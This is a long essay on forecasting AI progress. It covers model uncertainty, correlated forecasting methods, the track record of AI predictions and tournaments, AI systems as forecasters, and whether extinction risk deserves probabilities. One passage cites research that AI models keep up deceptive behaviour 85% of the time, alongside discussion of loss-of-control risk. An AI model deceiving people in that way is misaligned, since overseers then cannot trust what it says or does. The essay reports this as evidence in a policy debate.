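More runs reduce only the sampling error. In the invented example, the estimated 16% share has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 0.04 with a million. But the share would be 9% if the mean exponent needed were 31 instead of 30, and more runs can't show which mean is right.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to include such doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about physicists' assurances that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

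P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An argument or model gives only P(X given A), the probability of an event X if the argument or model A is sound. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if this one is mistaken. The chance that the argument is mistaken and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument. When an argument gives an extremely small probability, nearly all the risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

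The formula matters less when a model's probability is moderate, but it still makes confident forecasts less extreme. Halstead's adjustment is an example, though he did not derive it this way. If the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is 20% if the model is unsound, then the model's 70% forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. For January 2035, if the chance is 40% when the model is unsound, the model's 90% forecast becomes 80%.

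It is hard to choose what probability to use if the model is wrong, because forecasters then have to rely on cruder evidence, such as base rates, surveys or a prior like Davidson's. They also have to guess how likely the model is to be wrong. The five-year change between the two AI Futures models suggests that this chance is large. Since the model can be wrong in either direction, allowing for mistakes should usually widen the forecast as well as move it. Lifland expected mistakes to make his dates too early, but the November evidence showed that progress had been faster than the model implied.

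### Agreement between the three dating methods

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on the time horizon, the coding speed-up and revenue, gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs without calculating where they led, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He would be right if the methods had unrelated errors, because such errors would seldom produce the same date.

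But the three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including the growth of computing power and the returns to research, so a mistake there moves all three dates together. Their measurements (time horizon, engineers' speed-up and revenue) also tend to rise together when a company releases a much better coding system, whether the improvement is the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

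The same person also supplied the inputs for all three methods. For revenue, the forecasters expected Anthropic's growth to slow from ten times a year and used a median of five to seven times. Such choices may be reasonable, but a forecaster's general sense of the date could influence them and so affect every method. The team tried to avoid looking at results while choosing inputs, but conceded that it might have been unconsciously biased. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his inputs for it.

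The differences between forecasters also suggest that the methods don't determine the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same three methods, but their medians were 26 months apart. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them attributed much of the difference outside the model to intuition, because Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

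The formula for correlated forecasters gives a rough estimate of how much evidence the agreement provides. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.7, three methods provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent ones. The 0.7 is a guess, but the correlation would have to be much lower for the second and third methods to add much.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar inference on a larger scale. They argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but they warn that all these methods share serious limitations. Survey respondents and traders can read the modellers' forecasts, and all three groups see the same new AI systems. Sarma and colleagues also want people outside the AI companies to challenge the models' core assumptions and compare their predictions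 with outcomes. METR's November estimate allowed such a comparison, and the AI Futures Model had not predicted it, even though the model combined three methods.

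## How forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that HLMI will arrive in 2042, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and many of those forecasts reached their target dates in 2025 and 2026.

### Predictions since 1950

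Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it was stated as a probability, and the median answer if it came from a group. These rules can distort what people meant. Armstrong's method records "within 100 years" as 50 years and "in about 100 years" as 100, although the speakers probably had similar dates in mind.

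Predictions of human-level AI often differed by fifty years, but many placed it at a similar distance from the time they were made. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) expected it in 16 to 25 years. A popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off to embarrass them during their career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which contradicts another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

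Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their dates clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might therefore have the same faults. This is weak evidence, because the failed predictions were bound to be mostly short-range ones. For example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 22 years away.

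Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title, and Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

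| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, though each was small. A difference in predicted dates does not show who is right, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and surveys counted as single predictions. Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. The six predictions from before 1980 gave unusually early dates, but they are a poor sample of what researchers believed at the time. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people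 in the 1970s, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. More recent public statements also give dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them.

Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether forecasters should correct for past hype about AI. A few enthusiasts' failed predictions are a weak reason to do so. In the following years, most of the errors that researchers could score were forecasts that underestimated progress.

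### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament, which had four stages over four months. Participants wrote detailed reasons for their forecasts and refined both in teams. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasons that helped others forecast better. They hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

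Experts and superforecasters debated the risk of human extinction from AI, but their estimates converged very little. The Longterm Wiki gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% and the median superforecaster's as 0.38%. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive did change, but only the superforecasters came to agree more with one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of their dates shrank by 38%, while the spread among experts grew by 35%.

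By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
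| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their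 better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the formula that extended the trend.

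### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of the 421 respondents with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
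| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in ESPAI did. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its own newsletter, so they represented only its readers. Their forecasts were still good, which shows that a sample can predict events accurately without being representative of experts.

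LEAP's better-chosen panel did worse on some of the same measures. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts as a panelist alongside other people's. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the top score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. With so few problems,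 the standard error of the score is about 12 percentage points, so the result shows that the forecast was too low but not by how much.

The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was closer. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, a range AI had already reached in May. Todd forecast six hours and still thought that was likely in October.

Revenue forecasts missed by more. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even if respondents had started from that and assumed revenue would triple, the upper end of what many expected, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion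 by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. Less than two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, one of the seven problems, is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was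 correct, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They used the Riemann hypothesis to show that people cannot forecast the second kind. Nobody knew how to estimate when someone would have the insight to prove it, though its age suggested that a proof was not close.

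Other forecasters were also far off. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd had earlier given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035, but from only 17 forecasters. The question also requires that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the proof, so it might not resolve the question.

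LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. After the Riemann proof, their median forecast of 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16. The quarter of experts below 30% score 0.49 or worse, and the quarter above 81% score less than 0.04. The median expert was right that it would probably happen, but it took only about one of the 15 years the question allowed.

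Some forecasts held up. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

Company leaders were the main group who predicted dates that were too early, though only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. A delay of up to a year matters little for a product launch, but if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, something a leader expects in five years could take fifteen.

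### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Todd says almost everyone's AI forecasts missed over the past 18 months. It is harder to say whether the forecasts have a lasting bias that forecasters should now correct for, because the misses are not independent evidence.

The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. Suppose the superforecasters' figures for the four AI questions were the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be

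0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, far too small to blame on bad luck. But if all four depended on the general pace of AI, the chance of seeing them together could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, the chance of the least likely one. A good forecaster who makes predictions in many fields will occasionally have a surprise that large. By the formula for correlated errors, twenty misses whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count for about as much as two independent ones.

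By his own account, several of Todd's forecasts were too low for the same reason. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, so he often forecast something in between, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He had also expected a test score that rose from 2% to 4% to keep rising by similar steps, such as from 10% to 12%, although low scores that have just doubled are more likely to double again. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate, so adjusting now for his early errors would count them twice.

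According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting experts see the years from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure and expect a return to normal. They could be right that forecasters will be less surprised in future, but that would not mean AI will fall back to the path people once predicted. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technological progress, shocks are permanent, so forecasters should start from the present level and expect errors in either direction.

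The choice of questions can also make forecasters look biased, towards caution if an article concentrates on Riemann and revenue, or towards hype if it concentrates on hydrogen or the dates company leaders predicted. Scoring every question in a set fixed beforehand is fairer. In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven outcomes in the table above were higher than the median forecast. If the questions were independent and each outcome were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, five or more would be higher 23% of the time. Correlation between the questions makes such a lopsided result more likely. So these respondents, who already expected rapid progress, show no clear bias.

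The evidence of bias is stronger for superforecasters and the public, who Todd found had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training. If so, giving recent trends more weight would correct the bias better than subtracting a fixed number of years from every forecast date.

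An error in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics also does not easily carry over to forecasts of HLMI. Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training AI, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including AI research. Under both views, HLMI could arrive much later than progress in mathematics alone would suggest, because much human work cannot be tested this way.

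### From one year to thirty

A forecaster with a good record over one year may still be badly wrong over thirty. Suppose a quantity's yearly growth factor is 10% higher than forecast. After one year, the forecast is off by 10%, which could easily pass for noise, so a one-year test would rarely expose the mistake. After thirty years, the forecast is off by a factor of 17.

For each participant in the 2022 tournament, the Institute compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were therefore about as worried as the others, and their accuracy on these questions is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

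Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can also disagree about what those scores mean, and benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement. For example, someone may expect AI to master every benchmark and still think HLMI is decades away, because the benchmarks leave out most of what makes a job difficult.

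Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts beyond a few weeks. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Superforecasters had an advantage at both horizons, but accuracy fell as the horizon grew. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no measurable effect of horizon on accuracy in an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, but the tournament's questions were all fairly short-range, so the result cannot be applied to forecasts decades ahead.

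More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The two forecasts will receive almost the same score unless he has, in which case the experts will score better, though neither group will score well.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions, and they produce a track record much faster than people do. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about single events.

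The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Since the newest AI systems answer different questions, the Institute adjusts Brier scores, where lower is better, for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025 the superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. The Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended that trend and predicted that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

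AI systems may have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the other companies' systems the figure was 14% to 16%, so their parity is less certain. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

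LEAP's panelists had expected this to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The extended trend was again closer than the panel's forecasts, although the panel was forecasting when AI would beat the standard, not when it would match it.

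Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. Some market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, depend on data that AI can look up quickly. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute itself warns that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

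An AI system can also score well on market questions by copying the market price it is given. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 entrants on the ForecastBench leaderboard and found that 442 did worse than the price they had received. No entrant, including the superforecasters, clearly did better than the price after a correction for the number of tests. Matching the superforecasters on these questions therefore depends partly on not making the market's forecast worse.

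Results from live competitions agree with those from ForecastBench. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks AI is now close to competing with the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that it could not. He works with one of the companies that build such systems, and he compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. He thinks the systems' great advantage is the amount of research they can do. In half an hour, a system can do analysis that would take him a week, including reading election results in Amharic.

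All of these questions ask whether something will happen soon. Planners more often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a financial crisis is if a government adopts some policy. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The Institute's researchers think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect it to improve gradually.

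Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. A government may adopt the policy because the economy is already weak, and a crisis would then be more likely after the policy even if the policy did no harm. Nobody can rerun history without the policy to check. The Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

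AI systems have also made the same mistakes as people when forecasting AI. They were among the forecasters who gave a 5% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. According to the Institute's researchers, telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly does not help much, because the system raises every AI-related estimate without working out the consequences.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because their outcomes can take decades to be known. One idea is to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. This could produce thousands of scored long-range forecasts if no later information leaked in. But HLMI has not arrived in any period we could test, so a system that always ruled it out would have a perfect record on that question.

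## Whether such outcomes should be given probabilities

Some critics argue that governments should not act on a probability unless a record of accurate forecasts or a tested theory supports it. Defenders of probabilities answer that anyone who has to decide is relying on a guess anyway and should state it. Other researchers would replace a single probability with a range.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

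Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle, and they don't object to such estimates as research or as advice to companies. Their argument about public policy has three premises:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who reasonably doubt it.
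2. A forecaster can convince a doubter with a reference class of similar past events, a tested model of how the event comes about, or a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions.
3. Extinction or loss of control through AI has none of these.

Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either, because the count would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

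Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has one correct reference class and that cases differ only in degree, and the best reply starts from this concession. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data. Estimates for AI vary far more, but a poor reference class may still rule out some probabilities. A forecaster can also split the question into the chance of HLMI, for which there is some evidence, and the chance of disaster if HLMI arrives, but this helps less than it seems to. If the first chance is 80% and the second could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, the product still ranges from 0.08% to 16%.

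Tested models let scientists estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Models of AI rest on much weaker assumptions, such as that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, and these assumptions do not address loss of control.

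Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong, so a careful forecast always includes a guess. That is also true of asteroid forecasts. If governments may use those, some guesswork is acceptable, and the dispute is about how much to allow. Researchers can also test parts of the causal chain for AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

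Track records would be useful because forecasters' estimates differ so much. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' scores cannot show who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Being 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

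These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts are enough with the Brier score. Only the roughly 800 forecasts where the cautious forecaster says 1% and the other says less affect the comparison. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of that result if they were right.

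Exaggeration of rare risks can thus be detected in general. But nobody has 300 resolved questions about events like extinction through AI, and in the 2022 tournament the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. So the third premise is strongest on track records.

### The case for a single number

The oldest argument for precise probabilities concerns bets. It uses the betting interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. On this interpretation, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet on it. Suppose an analyst will buy or sell at $60 a ticket that pays $100 if HLMI arrives by 2040, and at $50 a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. Someone can sell the analyst both tickets for $110. Exactly one will pay out, so the analyst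 is certain to lose $10. If the prices added up to $90, the other person could gain $10 by buying both tickets instead. The analyst avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to $100, just as the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and similar bets can be made against someone whose prices break the other rules of probability.

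The Dutch book argument shows that probabilities should be consistent with one another, but not that they should be accurate. An analyst who gives HLMI by 2040 a 2% chance and one who gives it 98% are both safe from a Dutch book. The argument also assumes that people will buy and sell at the same price. An analyst who buys the first ticket only at $20 or less, and sells it only at $75 or more, can avoid a sure loss without settling on one probability. Defenders of single numbers object that the gap between the two prices may come from caution about betting and reveal little about what the analyst believes.

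Single numbers also make forecasts comparable. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, which no numerical score for ranges can guarantee, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, if organisers scored a range by whichever end was closer to the outcome, forecasters would do best to answer "0% to 100%". If they scored its midpoint, the width would not affect the score.

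Grace has a more practical reason for collecting researchers' guesses. She writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. She prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. But she thinks the survey results should often lead to closer study rather than action based on the exact figures.

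Her point supports stating the guess, but a decision rarely depends on an exact number. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a $50 million loss if some event happens, it saves money on average when the event's chance is above 2%. A government that takes the precaution is acting as if the chance is above 2%, but it doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 3% or 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor also wouldn't accept a guess as justification for restricting other people just because officials have to make one.

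### Ellsberg's urn

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random, and a winning bet on its color pays $1.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
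| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, choosing the known odds each time. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings. Such a person would prefer I to II only if they thought red was more likely than blue. They would prefer IV to III only if they thought blue or yellow was more likely than red or yellow, which implies that blue is more likely than red.

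The choices make sense for someone who compares the worst cases. Bet I wins with a chance of 1/3, while II might have no chance. Bet IV wins with a chance of 2/3, while III might win only 1/3 of the time. Researchers disagree about whether this is reasonable or a mistake. People may choose this way because they suspect a trick, since in real life someone who offers a bet with unknown odds often knows more than they do. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

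Defenders of single numbers can also represent the amount of evidence by how much a probability moves when new evidence arrives. Under Laplace's rule, a coin that has landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses has a 50% chance of heads next time, and one more head raises that to 50.5%. A coin nobody has tossed also starts at 50%, but one head raises it to 67%. The size of the change distinguishes the two states of knowledge, but it does not explain why someone would rather bet on the first coin, since both bets have the same expected winnings.

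### A set of probabilities instead of one

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions. Keynes argued in 1921 that people cannot give every probability a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. The set can be pictured as a committee in which each member holds one complete and consistent distribution. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. The lowest and highest figures are the lower and upper probabilities. Only what all the members agree on counts as a definite belief. A range of 20% to 75% for HLMI by 2040 therefore means that the members' probabilities span that range, not that a true probability lies somewhere inside it.

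When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately. Suppose the range for some hypothesis is 10% to 50%, and all the members think a test result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The result triples everyone's odds, and the range becomes 25% to 75%. A second independent result of the same strength makes it 50% to 90%, and a third makes it 75% to 96%. The range widens at first but narrows with enough evidence.

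Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities across members. Suppose they all give HLMI by 2040 a 50% chance, but disagree about how likely a serious AI accident is with and without it. According to one member, an accident has a 75% chance if HLMI is coming by 2040 and a 25% chance if it is not, because an accident would be a sign of powerful systems. According to another, these chances are reversed, because an accident would bring regulation that delays HLMI. Their probabilities for HLMI by 2040 will then range from 25% to 75% whether or not an accident happens.

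Philosophers call this widening "dilation". Roger White objects that if people know their belief will widen no matter what they learn, they should already hold the wider belief. Supporters of ranges reply that the estimates of a group of reasonable people would move apart in the same way, and that their initial agreement on 50% hid a disagreement about how to read the evidence.

### Ranges that never narrow

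A range that starts wide enough may never narrow, a problem known as belief inertia. If the members' initial probabilities cover everything between 0% and 100%, the three test results above don't change the range. A member who started at 1.6% is now at 30%, and every other probability in the range is likewise now held by a member who started lower.

Excluding extreme opinions from a set does not ensure that evidence will narrow the range of those that remain. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. If every member of the set must start with a chance of heads between 20% and 80%, one permitted member reasons as if they had already seen 6,500 heads and 1,833 tails, a 78% chance of heads. After the real tosses, this member's estimate is still 7,000 / 9,333, or 75%. Vallinder proves that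 however long the tossing goes on, the members' estimates will still include every value between 20% and 80%.

He suggests that limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to tails would allow learning, but the member in this example has a ratio of only 3.5. Limiting the total number of imaginary tosses does allow it. If no member may start with more than ten imaginary tosses, the range after 1,000 real ones is at most 49.5% to 50.5%.

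But nothing in the evidence requires a limit of ten. Many people adopt ranges because they think a precise number goes beyond the evidence, and a limit on stubbornness also goes beyond it. Vallinder argues that without such choices, nearly every belief would stay as vague as possible until the evidence settled it completely. The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia in the case of the coin, because someone who knows nothing about the coin also does not know what to learn from the tosses. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of ranges avoids inertia. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, sees a further problem in that a person's beliefs could depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

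An analyst can therefore give HLMI a range of probabilities, but must use judgement to exclude some opinions, including those that no realistic amount of evidence would change. This is still somewhat arbitrary, but less so than choosing a single number.

### Choices that a range leaves open

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that ranges also fail as a guide to action. In his example, someone offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so nobody who cares only about money should refuse both.

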